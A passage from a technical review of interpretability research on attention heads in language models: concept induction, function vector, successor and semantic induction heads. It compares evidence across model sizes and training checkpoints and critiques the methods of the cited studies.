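A further experiment tested whether concept induction heads carry a meaning that is independent of language. Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b a prompt that translates the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and saved the outputs of its top concept induction heads at the end of the prompt. They inserted these outputs into a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". The heads had changed the word, while the rest of the model still determined the language. (Function vector heads, a separate kind, had the opposite effect in some language pairs: patching them changed the language and kept the word.)

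The patch worked best with 80 heads, about 8% of the model's total. Feucht (2026) reported a success rate of almost 40% in *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, the slides for a talk. That is close to Llama-2-7b's normal accuracy in translating from Japanese to Chinese, so the patch probably works about as well as it could. Llama-3-8b gave similar results. There are no published results of this kind for OLMo-2-7b or Pythia-6.9b.

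In a November 2025 follow-up, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau tested whether the vectors inside Llama-2-7b satisfy word analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing. They put each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and saved the model's internal vector at the word's last token. They then multiplied this vector by a matrix that combines the weights of the 80 concept induction heads, to extract the part that the heads would copy if they attended to that word alone. An analogy counted as correct if the right word was the nearest to the result of all the words in the task.

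Accuracy was 80% with this step and 47% with the raw vectors, although the paper doesn't specify which tasks the figures cover. For capital cities, the arithmetic was about as accurate as Llama-2-7b itself was with five examples. Changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding", worked better with a matrix built from token induction heads. Concept induction heads therefore seem to read a word's meaning from the vector, while token induction heads read its written form from the same vector.

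The same matrix can also show which meaning a word has in context. Feucht and colleagues applied it to the last token of "cardinals" and got words related to sports, Catholicism or birds, depending on the prompt. All of this work on single vectors used Llama-2-7b, so it is further evidence for the heads in that model but not in smaller ones.

### The mixed result in Pythia-6.9b

Pythia-6.9b has heads with the expected scores and attention. Disabling its concept induction heads harms translation, synonyms and antonyms much more than exact copying, but disabling its token induction heads also harms those three tasks. Capitalisation and the copying of English words remain fairly accurate.

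Feucht and colleagues write that they "do not have a good explanation" for this, but suggest that the two kinds of head may be partly fused in Pythia because it was trained on so little text. Their other results offer some support, since more of the highest-scoring heads appear in both rankings in Pythia-6.9b than in either Llama model. However, the same is true of OLMo-2-7b, which was trained on thirteen times as much text as Pythia, so a shortage of text can't be the only cause of overlap.

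Another possibility is that translation, synonyms and antonyms are fragile in Pythia, and that disabling any important heads would harm them. The two ablations have opposite effects in Llama-2-7b, which rules out this explanation for that model, but it remains possible for Pythia because both ablations harm the tasks that depend on meaning. Disabling the same number of random heads would help to test this explanation, but the published comparisons are only between tasks and between the two kinds of head.

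Pythia also paraphrased badly. With 32 token induction heads disabled, it began the test sentence correctly but then added a claim, absent from the original, that the writer was "in agreement with them". When the researchers disabled only 16 heads and gave it more of the sentence to start from, it copied the sentence almost word for word, moving one phrase. With 32 heads disabled, it copied none of the words from an English word list and repeated "English-French dictionary" instead. OLMo-2-7b also failed to copy the list, though it paraphrased the sentence well.

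If the two kinds of head are fused in Pythia, they might be at an early stage of separating. Feucht and colleagues scored heads at many of the public checkpoints of OLMo and Pythia, which are copies of the models saved during training. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the strongest concept induction heads first had high token copying scores and later changed roles. This suggests that concept induction heads can develop out of token induction heads, and that a model with less training might have more heads partway through the change. However, the pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b, the model this idea is meant to explain.

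Repeating the ablations on an OLMo-2-7b checkpoint from around 0.3 trillion tokens would be a more direct test. If the checkpoint behaved like Pythia-6.9b, the amount of training text would be a good explanation. If the two kinds of head were already separate, something else about Pythia would have to be responsible. Either result would help in interpreting smaller models, where limited training can easily be mistaken for an effect of size.

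It is reasonable to claim that Pythia-6.9b has concept induction heads, but for now the evidence is weaker than for the other three models. Its heads pass the tests of copying and attention, and removing them has roughly the expected effect. However, its two kinds of induction head are not cleanly separated, and no translation experiment has shown what its heads carry, as one did for the Llama models.

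### How the score could miss a weak head

The strongest concept induction head in Llama-2-7b has a score of only 0.0011, meaning that patching it raises the probability of the second token by about a tenth of a percentage point. Its score is still roughly ten times that of the next head. It may not be a typical concept induction head, since it is also the model's strongest function vector head.

The other 79 heads in the translation experiment therefore have scores of about 0.0001 or less. An average that small could come from one name out of 1,024 becoming 10 percentage points more likely while the rest didn't change. So the ranking of the weaker heads is probably quite noisy, even though the group as a whole clearly matters.

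Feucht and colleagues rank heads by score without setting a significance threshold, unlike Yang and colleagues in their test for symbolic heads. Their ranking will therefore produce a list of top heads even in a model with no concept induction heads. A search in a small model would need a threshold, or an ablation test to check that the top heads act as concept induction heads. But a strict threshold could exclude heads that matter together, if each is as weak as most of the 80 in Llama-2-7b.

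The score also depends on whether the model has learned the test words. Each word has at least two tokens, and a head can copy the meaning of "waxwing" only if earlier layers have recognised that *w*, *ax* and *wing* form a word. A small model may never have learned this for rare words or names. Its heads would then score low because they had no meaning to copy, even if they worked well on common words.

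Whether the model can complete or translate the word elsewhere would be a better test of recognition than whether it can copy the word in the clean prompt, because token induction heads can copy *w*, *ax*, *wing* without recognising the word. A small model might also recognise a word but give *ax* a low probability after *w*, and the same increase in the logit of *ax* from a head would then raise its probability less. Measuring the change in logits would reduce this problem, and patching several heads together would make it easier to detect an effect spread among them.

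### Tests in smaller models

As of December 2026, there seem to be no published concept copying scores for any model smaller than Llama-2-7b, which has 6.7 billion parameters. All four models passed the test, so the results don't yet show a size below which concept induction heads disappear.

A later paper, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), reports "concept induction heads" in a much smaller model, but it uses a different test. It studies how models choose pronouns when a text mentions two people. In one example, a technician is "he" and a customer is "she", and the model has to choose the pronoun for a later sentence about the technician. The correct choice is "he", the pronoun already paired with that occupation, but a model that copies the most recent pronoun may get it wrong.

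They searched for heads that help the model retrieve the technician's pronoun, then disabled them on 50 new examples. The last column gives the change in accuracy when they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Model | Heads disabled | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Random heads, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 11 | 94% | 16% | −7 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 11 | 80% | 16% | 0 |
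| Qwen2.5 7B | 29 | 88% | 30% | −7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 11 | 100% | 96% | −4 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 23 | 98% | 86% | −2 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 16 | 98% | 70% | 0 |

A few heads in OLMo-2 1B clearly have a strong influence on which pronoun the model copies. Guessing among three pronouns would give about 33%, so at 16% the model must have begun to favour a wrong one.

It is much less certain whether the heads copy meanings. "He", "she" and "they" are single tokens, and the two kinds of head are hardest to separate on single-token words. Trinley and colleagues did not test whether the heads attend to the ends of longer words, or whether they can translate a word from one language to another.

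Their method of selecting heads is also a problem. They patched each head's output from a prompt that mentions the technician first into one that mentions the customer first, and looked for a rise in the technician's pronoun. They reason that a head that binds "he" to the technician will ignore sentence order. But such a head would have the same output in both prompts, so patching it would change nothing. The heads that pass this test must therefore be sensitive to the order in some way.

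The results for Llama also suggest that the two methods find different heads. In Llama-3.1 8B, disabling the selected heads did no more damage than disabling random ones, while Feucht and colleagues found clear concept induction heads in the closely related Llama-3-8b. Trinley and colleagues suggest that the copying is spread over more heads in Llama. OLMo-2 1B is therefore the smallest model reported to have "concept induction heads" by name, but Llama-2-7b remains the smallest reported to have heads that copy multi-token words, with Pythia-6.9b only slightly larger. An obvious next step would be to run the concept copying score, whose code is public, on OLMo-2 1B.

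Translation is another way to look for heads that handle meaning. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) studied models as small as the smallest Gemma-3, which has 270 million parameters. They gave each model five example sentences with translations, then either put the translations into a mixture of languages, to hide which language to use, or replaced them with unrelated sentences in the right language, to hide that the two sentences should mean the same thing.

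Different heads repaired the two kinds of damage. In Gemma-3 12B, the top 5% of heads for language and the top 5% for meaning overlapped little, and strengthening about 1% of each was enough to make the model translate without instructions.

These "translation heads" are probably not concept induction heads, even though they concern meaning. Lasnier and colleagues patch in a head's average output over many prompts. An average over unrelated sentences can't carry the meaning of any one of them, but it can carry the instruction to preserve meaning, which is closer to what a function vector does. Finding translation heads in a small model would therefore show that the model represents the task, but not which heads carry the words.

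*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) uses "concept" in yet another sense, to mean an abstract pattern such as AAABAAA. It covers 17 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and looks for heads that represent the pattern in the same way in German words, English words and symbols. In all 17 models, disabling these heads did more damage than disabling random ones. The heads have more in common with symbolic heads than with those that copy "waxwing", and the result doesn't show whether a 3-billion-parameter model copies whole words.

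## Function vector heads from 70 million to 7 billion parameters

The search for concept induction heads stopped at 6.7 billion parameters, and the only models below 2 billion in the search for symbolic heads were GPT-2 models. Function vector heads, which carry a compact code for the task shown in a prompt's examples, are closely related and have been studied in a much wider range of models. Yin and Steinhardt measured them in twelve: seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B.

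### Scoring a head by what it restores

Yin and Steinhardt score heads by the method of Todd and colleagues, with ten examples in each prompt. They shuffle the answers among the examples, put back one head's average output from intact prompts, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes:

function vector score = average of [P′(y) − P(y)]

Here y is the right answer, P is its probability in the shuffled prompt, and P′ is its probability after the replacement. A score of 0.05 means the head raises the probability of the right answer by 5 percentage points on average. The average covers 100 prompts for each of 37 tasks, including translation, past tenses, capital cities and picking the animal out of a list.

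Yin and Steinhardt call the top 2% of heads in each model its function vector heads, and do the same for token induction heads. They set no significance threshold, so every model has some function vector heads by definition, from one in Pythia 70M to about 20 in Pythia 6.9B.

In seven of the twelve models, no head is on both the function vector list and the token induction list. In the other five, 5–15% of the listed heads are on both. The lack of overlap in Pythia 70M is weak evidence of separation because each list contains only one head. The two scores are also related. In most models, the function vector heads have higher token induction scores than about 90–95% of all heads, and the token induction heads rank similarly high by function vector score.

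### What happens without the heads

The ablations show more clearly whether the heads matter. Yin and Steinhardt disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads by replacing their outputs with an average. They scored the heads on 26 of the tasks and tested the models on 19 others, so a head couldn't look important just because they had selected it on the same task.

Because the two scores are related, disabling the best token induction heads also disables some heads with high function vector scores. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations, leaving the top 2% of function vector heads alone when they disabled token induction heads, and vice versa.

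They report that disabling function vector heads hurts few-shot accuracy more than disabling token induction heads in all twelve models, and that the gap widens with model size. With the exclusion rule, disabling token induction heads in models above 1 billion parameters did about as little damage as disabling random heads. However, they describe the two effects as similar in Pythia 70M, the smallest model, so the claim about all twelve is a little too strong.

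Part of the widening gap could be a floor effect, since a model that rarely gives the right answer has little accuracy to lose. Judging by Yin and Steinhardt's charts, Pythia 70M gets about 10% of the answers right before any ablation, compared with about 60% for Llama 2 7B. On translation from French to English, Pythia 70M gets about 1% right and Pythia 1B about half. The two ablations may therefore have nearly equal effects in Pythia 70M only because neither could lower its accuracy much. But a floor effect can't explain why token induction heads stop mattering in the larger models, which have more accuracy to lose.

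The other measure of in-context learning, the improvement in prediction between the 50th and the 500th token, gave nearly the opposite result. In the smallest models, ablating either token induction heads or function vector heads had little more effect than ablating random heads. From GPT-2 Medium upwards, token induction heads mattered more than function vector heads, though less clearly in larger models.

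A newer study supports the few-shot result in models outside these three families. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens. One was a standard model with 3 billion parameters. Another started with four layers and grew to 36 by copying them during training. The third ran a block of eight layers twice, which gave it the same depth with fewer parameters.

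Disabling function vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than disabling token induction heads in all three models (standard, grown and looped). When Kapl and colleagues disabled a larger share of the token induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more accuracy than the standard one. The grown model has as many layers as the standard model and was trained on the same text, so the way a model acquires its layers, and not only its size, can change how much it relies on each kind of head.

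### Why the scores don't follow size

If small models lacked function vector heads, we would expect scores to rise with model size. The table gives the score of the strongest head in each model, estimated from the scales of the published charts. A head's width is how many numbers it uses to represent what it takes from each token.

| Model | Heads | Width of each head | Strongest function vector score |
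|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 48 | 64 | 0.005 |
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 64 | 0.04 |
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 64 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 384 | 64 | 0.05 |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 64 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 Large | 720 | 64 | 0.03 |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 256 | 0.12 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 128 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 64 | 0.05 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1,024 | 80 | 0.05 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 128 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 128 | 0.015 |

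Pythia 70M has the lowest score, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small for function vector heads to emerge. Llama 2 7B has the next lowest score, although it is about a hundred times as large and does best on the tasks. They suggest that its architecture might explain the low score.

To explain the high scores of Pythia 1B and 1.4B, they propose that heads are stronger when they are wide relative to the size of the model. This is plausible, since a wider head can carry more information. But the effect of head width is hard to separate from that of the number of heads, because both models divide each layer's 2,048 numbers among their heads, so wider heads also mean fewer heads.

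Llama 2 7B has the same width and the same number of layers and heads as Pythia 6.9B, but its strongest head scores less than a third as high. Neither width nor the number of heads explains this difference. The two models differ in other design details and in their training, including the amount of text.

A working function vector head can have a low score for several reasons. The most basic is that the score, like the concept copying score, is a difference in probability, so it depends on how well the model does the task. If a model given intact examples assigns the right answer a probability of only 10%, a head that restores a twentieth of that scores 0.005. If the model assigns it 60%, a head that restores the same fraction scores 0.03.

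As a rough correction, we can divide each model's strongest score by its few-shot accuracy. This gives about 5% for Pythia 70M and 2.5% for Llama 2 7B, which reverses their order. The correction is rough because accuracy is not the same as the probability of the right answer, and the models get some questions right even with shuffled examples. But it is enough to show that we can't rank these two models by their raw scores.

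Averaging over 37 tasks also hides specialised heads. A head that raised the probability of the right answer by 20 percentage points on one task and did nothing on the other 36 would score 0.0054, about the same as the best head in Pythia 70M.

Some heads help on one task and hurt on another. Wang, who selected heads by a different method, identified a group in Pythia 410M that worked against the right answer when the model labelled pairs of digits. The same group helped on opposites, where disabling it lowered the logit of the right answer by 1.56. On capital cities, disabling it made the right answer slightly more likely. Averaging over tasks would understate how much such heads help on the tasks where they are useful.

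The scores of Pythia 70M's heads are a good reason to doubt that it has function vector heads. They range from about −0.004 to 0.005, almost as far below zero as above it, as they might if they were mostly noise. In Pythia 1B, the scores range from about −0.02 to 0.12, so the best heads clearly stand out.

Yin and Steinhardt also tested the top heads of each model as a group. They combined these heads into a function vector for each task and inserted it a third of the way through the model's layers while the model processed prompts with shuffled answers. Over 40 tasks, this restored most of the accuracy that the models had with intact examples, with Pythia 2.8B the only exception they report. Wessel later used a similar method in Gemma-2 2B, with prompts that contained no examples.

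The function vector worked in Llama 2 7B but failed in Pythia 2.8B, even though Pythia's strongest head scores about three times as high as Llama's, which has the second-lowest score. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that Pythia 2.8B's narrower heads are the cause. The choice of layer could also be the cause, since they used the layer a third of the way through every model, and that may be the wrong depth for Pythia 2.8B.

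Pythia 70M is not an exception, but this is weak evidence because the model had only about 10% accuracy to restore and its "group" is one head. I would therefore call GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, the smallest model with fairly clear evidence of function vector heads. It is still unclear whether Pythia 70M has them.

### When the heads appear in training

Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads in eight saved checkpoints from the training of each of the seven Pythia models. Token induction heads appeared near step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads near step 16,000, regardless of model size.

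According to *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced these models, every size used 2,097,152 tokens per step. The steps therefore convert directly to amounts of text:

| Kind of head | Step | Training tokens | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token induction | 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.7% |
| Function vector | 16,000 | 33.6 billion | 11% |

The timing seems to depend much more on the amount of training text than on model size. Models with 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters reached each stage after roughly the same number of tokens, although the larger one used far more computation to process them. Kapl and colleagues also found that function vector heads emerge later than token induction heads in their 3-billion-parameter models.

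However, eight points are too few to locate the onset precisely. One model size could have reached a stage after twice as many tokens as another without the difference showing up. EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints for each model, including one every 1,000 steps, so anyone could repeat the measurement at more checkpoints without training a model.

Token induction scores rise sharply and then level off or fall slightly, while function vector scores rise gradually until the end of training. Pythia 70M may be an exception. The scale on the chart of its individual heads during training reaches 0.015, about three times the strongest score in the finished model. Unless this difference comes from using different samples of prompts, the model had a stronger function vector head earlier in training and partly lost it, which would count against the idea that it was too small to form one.

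Few-shot accuracy starts to improve near step 1,000, well before the function vector heads appear, so something else must produce the early gains, probably token induction heads. Many of the later function vector heads also begin as token induction heads. In Pythia 6.9B, for example, one head's token induction score rises first, then falls as its function vector score rises. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction.

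They offer two explanations. Token induction might be an early version of the function vector mechanism, which the model drops once the better mechanism develops. Or these heads might do both jobs, with their token induction scores falling as more of their attention goes to other work. They prefer the first explanation, because function vector heads without high token induction scores still matter a great deal to few-shot accuracy. But it doesn't explain the function vector heads that never had high token induction scores during training.

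Feucht and colleagues saw a similar change in OLMo-2-7b, where some concept induction heads started out copying tokens. If abstract heads often develop out of token induction heads, a small model with many strong token induction heads may develop them too if it is trained for long enough. For function vector heads, 34 billion tokens seem to be enough, which is less than 2% of the 2 trillion tokens used for Gemma-2 2B. Symbolic heads may well need more, but nobody seems to have checked by running Yang and colleagues' test on a series of checkpoints.

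### From function vector heads to symbolic heads

These results for function vector heads may not apply to symbolic heads in small models. Yang and colleagues found that symbolic induction heads and function vector heads were nearly the same (r = 0.86), but only on one task in one model, Llama-3.1 70B, which has ten times as many parameters as the largest model in Yin and Steinhardt's study.

Only the four GPT-2 models appear in both studies. In all four, some heads get fairly high function vector scores and some pass the test for symbolic induction, as we would expect if the two kinds of head were the same. Nobody has published a comparison of the two lists of heads, though both scores are easy to compute on models this small.

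Even if every function vector head were a symbolic induction head, finding function vector heads in a small model would establish only the second stage of the three-stage circuit. Their presence is not a reason to expect symbol abstraction heads, which the GPT-2 models mostly lack even though they have function vector heads.

GPT-2's weakness on the identity rules is more puzzling in light of one of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, in which the model sees lists of five words and has to give the first word of each. This is close to repeating the first item in an ABA pattern, and GPT-2 Medium seems to get nearly all of these right, judging by the scale of its chart. It can apparently learn to repeat the first item from ten examples when the items are real words, so some of its trouble with ABA and ABB may come from the random tokens or the layout of the prompt.

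*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as "1 + 1 = 3". It identifies a set of heads that each contribute part of the instruction to add one. None of them are function vector heads, although their role sounds similar. The same kind of mechanism appeared in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B.

Work by Opiełka and colleagues on question formats suggests that function vectors are less abstract than they look, which would be a deeper problem. They tested Llama-3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen2.5 7B and 72B on seven relations, each in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice. They used 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in total.

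To look for heads that ignore the format, they compared each head's outputs for every pair of prompts. A head scores highly if its outputs are similar whenever two prompts share a relation, whatever their formats. They call the sum of the best such heads' outputs a concept vector. (These heads represent a relation and are not the concept induction heads that copy whole words.)

The next table shows how many heads in each model rank highly both on this measure and on the function vector score. The last column gives the overlap expected between two random lists of 100 heads, calculated from the number of heads in the model.

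| Model | Heads | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 100 | Expected by chance in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5,120 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

Opiełka and colleagues describe the two sets as largely distinct, which is true of the strongest heads. Further down the lists, the overlap is about three times chance, and more than six times chance in Qwen2.5 72B, so the two properties are related, much as token induction and function vector scores are.

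An example from Llama-3.1 70B shows what the difference means in practice. The prompt mixes three examples of opposites with two translations from English into French, then asks about "salty". Left alone, the model leans towards the French word and gives "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The researchers then added a vector for opposites, taken from prompts in one of the three formats:

| Source of the vector | Effect of the function vector | Effect of the concept vector |
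|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" rises by 56 points | "sweet" rises by 49 points |
| Open-ended, French | parts of French words rise | "sweet" rises by 54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket rises by 53 points | "sweet" rises by 35 points |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts makes the model start a multiple-choice answer. The concept vector has much the same effect whichever prompts it comes from. However, it does little in a prompt without examples, so it seems able to strengthen a relation the prompt already suggests but not to introduce one.

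Opiełka and colleagues had always patched between prompts of the same format, so they also checked whether this had made them miss the format-independent heads. They inserted head outputs from prompts in one format into prompts in another, in all six combinations. Each time, the five heads with the largest effects included at least one of the top function vector heads and none of the top format-independent heads. The strongest head raised the right answer's probability by 41 points from French into English and by 23 points from multiple choice into English, but by no more than 2 points into multiple choice. Function vector heads can thus carry useful information from one format to another, at least in some directions.

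The function vector score finds heads by their effect on the answer, so in small models it could miss the most abstract heads. The smallest model that Opiełka and colleagues tested has 7 billion parameters, so we don't know whether format-independent heads exist in smaller ones. Their similarity measure would suit a search for such heads, since it compares only the heads' outputs and doesn't require the model to answer correctly.

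## Simpler abstract heads in smaller models

GPT-2 Small has fairly clear function vector heads, while Pythia 70M may have none. In models of about this size and smaller, researchers have found other heads that do more than copy tokens. Their work, such as turning "Monday" into "Tuesday", is simpler than that of concept induction or symbolic heads, so a small model can have them and still lack the more abstract kinds. But they give some idea of how abstract a small model's heads can be. Most of this research dates from 2023 and 2024, before the tests for concept induction and symbolic heads existed.

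### Successor heads

A successor head takes an item in a familiar sequence and raises the logit of the next one. If it attends to "Monday", it promotes "Tuesday", and if it attends to "1", it promotes "2". In *Mechanistically Interpreting Time in GPT-2 Small*, Gould, Ho and colleagues studied how the model completes "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". Two of its 144 heads were mostly responsible for the completion, and the finding extended to months and numbers.

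Gould and others then searched more widely, and in a 2023 paper they reported successor heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models. The smallest was presumably a Pythia, because the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters and the smallest Llama-2 about 7 billion. EleutherAI released a 31-million-parameter Pythia in addition to the main set.

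Researchers at Anthropic later repeated the test in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles. They ran each item through the model as far as the first MLP and saved the resulting vector. They then calculated what each head would output if it attended only to that vector, and checked which other item this output raised most. A head's score is the share of items for which that item was the correct successor. The best head scored about 80%.

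This kind of test suits small models because the model doesn't have to complete a task correctly. Only the order of the logits matters, so a weak head can score as highly as a strong one. But the test shows what a head would do if it attended to "Monday", not whether the model relies on that head. It also ignores tokens outside the sequences, so a head can pass even if it promotes "the" more than "Tuesday".

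Successor heads are abstract in that the same head can handle days, months and numbers. The 2023 paper traced this to features that repeat every ten items, which it found in models of different designs and sizes. But the model learns these sequences in training, while a symbolic head has to work with a rule that the model picks up from the prompt, and with tokens such as "iac" that have no natural successor. A concept induction head also depends on the prompt because it copies a word that appeared earlier, whereas a successor head can promote a word that hasn't appeared.

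### Heads that link related words

Semantic induction heads connect related words in a text. In a text about a nice pen for writing, such a head might attend to "pen" and raise the logit of "nice" or "writing". In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for these heads in InternLM2-1.8B, which has 384 heads in 24 layers.

Ren and colleagues used 1,000 paragraphs annotated with relations between things mentioned in the text. They tested three grammatical relations (subject and verb, verb and object, modifier and modified word) and seven semantic ones, such as "used for" and "part of". For the semantic relations, they replaced each name or term with a single capital letter, because many span several tokens. This prevented the heads from relying on stored knowledge, such as that pens are used for writing, but it also removed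 the multi-token words that distinguish concept induction from token induction.

To score a head on a pair such as "pen" and "writing", they find later positions where the head attends to "pen" more than 2.2 times as strongly as to any other token. They convert the head's output there into a probability p for each token. They then calculate how far each earlier token w rises above the average for all the earlier tokens, counting anything below the average as zero:

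q(w) = max(0, p(w) − average p)

relation index = q(writing) / sum of q over all earlier tokens

The index is 1 if "writing" is the only earlier token above the average, and 0 if "writing" isn't above it.

The strongest heads had an index of nearly 0.3 for subjects and objects, and slightly lower for modifiers. As a baseline, Ren and colleagues replaced the related word with the tenth token of the text, and every head scored below 0.1. About ten heads stood out for objects, while the subject relation was spread over more heads. Each semantic relation had between 5 and 15 high-scoring heads.

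The baseline doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. Related words tend to be close together, so a head that promotes any word near the one it attends to would also do better on related words than on the tenth token. An unrelated word at the same distance would be a fairer baseline. Ren and colleagues also didn't patch or disable the heads, so the scores don't show whether the model uses the heads.

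Even if we accept the scores, semantic induction heads differ from both of the more abstract kinds. Feucht and colleagues' concept induction heads attend to a word and copy its meaning, while a semantic induction head attends to one word and promotes a different one. Yang and colleagues' symbol abstraction heads give a token a role that depends only on which tokens in the example match, whereas "used for" is a particular relation between two words. Ren and colleagues did not test whether later heads could use that relation as a variable.

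Later patching and ablation studies of concept induction and symbolic heads have not included InternLM2-1.8B, so the semantic induction result is still a correlation observed in one model.

### When the simpler heads form

Ren and colleagues also trained a model of about 1 billion parameters and saved a copy every 200 steps. Each step used about 4.1 million tokens. They tested the copies on small classification tasks, such as labelling "apple, January" as 0 and "April, orange" as 1 according to whether the fruit or the month comes first.

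| Ability | Step at which it appears | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting later tokens in a text better than early ones | from the start | from the start |
| Answering in the right format, such as with a number | about 400 | 1.6 billion |
| Giving the right answer | about 1,000 to 2,000 | 4 to 8 billion |

Some semantic induction heads began to strengthen at the start of training, and others after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, when the model was starting to give right answers. Ren and colleagues infer from this timing that the heads play a crucial role in in-context learning. The timing is weak support for such a strong conclusion, because many parts of a model change during the same period. The charts also show only a sample of heads, chosen because their scores rose.

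The copying scores of some other heads began to fall at about step 1,000. Ren and colleagues suggest that direct copying sometimes leads to wrong answers. Yin and Steinhardt later found that some heads in Pythia similarly lost their token induction scores as they became function vector heads.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared the timing across model sizes in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They followed four kinds of head through the training of five Pythia models, with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. The four kinds were token induction heads, successor heads, name-mover heads and copy suppression heads. The last two help with sentences such as "After Tom and Anna sat down, Tom passed the salt to", where the answer is "Anna". Name-mover heads copy the right name, and copy suppression heads make a repeated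 name less likely.

| Kind of head | Training tokens when it appears |
|---|---|
| Token induction | soon after 2 billion in most models |
| Successor | at around the same time |
| Name-mover | 2 to 8 billion |
| Copy suppression | in the same period, but at varying speeds |

These ranges were similar in all five models, although the largest has 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger models didn't necessarily learn the tasks sooner either. On the sentences with two names, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 billion and 12 billion learned at about the same rate as the one with 160 million.

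For each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues searched for the smallest set of connections that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance on the task, then added up the scores of the heads in that set. They counted only heads that were already contributing to the task, so the heads were to some extent bound to appear at about the same time as the ability. They also normalised the totals across checkpoints, so the results are better evidence of when the heads form than of how strong they are at each model size.

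The timing is also imprecise. Most Pythia checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, so only three or four fall between 2 and 8 billion tokens. A difference of a billion tokens between two models would be easy to miss.

All four kinds still form well before function vector heads, which appear at around 34 billion tokens in the same family. Successor behaviour later declined in the heads that Tigges and colleagues tracked, but the models stayed just as good at the task that uses it, completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may have been contributing to the task, each with a larger effect.

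### Networks trained only on templates

Al-Saeedi and Harma trained very small transformers almost entirely on abstract patterns rather than ordinary text, which requires a model to learn many things at once. Judging by their width and depth, the networks have fewer than a million parameters each, far fewer than any of the language models above.

Each pattern, or template, has eight positions filled by three symbols, such as ABCABCAB. Replacing the symbols with three different digits gives an example such as 12312312. There are 504 ways to choose the digits for each template. A training sequence contains four examples of the same template, followed by a list of the digits in each one:

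12312312 | 45645645 | 78978978 | 15915915 | 123 | 456 | 789 | 159

In the main test, the network must predict the last digit of the fourth example, for templates held out of the training data. By then, it has seen the whole template three times, and the digit it needs has already appeared in the current example.

| Network | Accuracy on the last digit |
|---|---|
| 1 layer, 8 heads | failed in all four runs |
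| 2 layers, 4 heads | perfect in two runs, 96–98% in two, at most 60% in one |
| 3 layers, 2 heads | perfect in three runs, about 98% in two |

All the networks, including those with one layer, learned to list the digits at the end. In a second version of the task, the lists came before the examples, and two-layer networks reached perfect accuracy in every run.

Some of the held-out templates may have appeared in the training data. Al-Saeedi and Harma report 1,806 different templates after removing duplicates, and used 80% for training. But there are only 966 ways to fill eight positions with three symbols when the symbols' names don't matter. They excluded the 63 in which the last symbol appears nowhere else, which should leave 903, exactly half the reported number. If the data contained each template twice under different letters, a random split would have put about 80% of the test templates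 in the training data too.

This would weaken the claim that the networks can handle new templates, but they would still have to infer each sequence's template from its first example. The failure of the one-layer networks also fits the earlier finding that a standard transformer needs at least two layers for induction.

In successful networks, Al-Saeedi and Harma found what they call an abstraction head. From each digit in a later example, this head attends mostly to the position in the first example that corresponds to the next digit. This makes it more like a symbolic induction head than a symbol abstraction head, which compares tokens within one example. In the runs they examined, it appeared only in the second or third layer.

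The evidence for this head comes only from attention patterns. Al-Saeedi and Harma did not disable the head or patch its output, so they did not test whether it causes the correct answers. In the second version of the task, some networks succeeded without developing a similar head. A head could also produce this attention pattern without representing roles. Every example has the same length, so the head could find the corresponding position by counting back a fixed number of tokens. Other parts of the network might then work out which digit belongs there.

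The experiment shows that a two-layer network can learn to complete abstract patterns, so a lack of parameters can't by itself explain why GPT-2 XL has so few symbol abstraction heads. But a small model might not learn the same thing from ordinary text. In the experiment, nearly every training example rewards the network for finding the template. In books and web pages, such patterns are rare, and a model can reduce its errors much more by learning common words, grammar and facts. Token induction may also be enough, because repeated text usually repeats the same tokens.

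This task is also easier because it uses only nine digits, and every digit appears in every role during training. The networks could learn to compare each pair of digits separately. The identity rule task draws its tokens from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so a language model would need a much more general way to detect a match.

### Marking which items belong together

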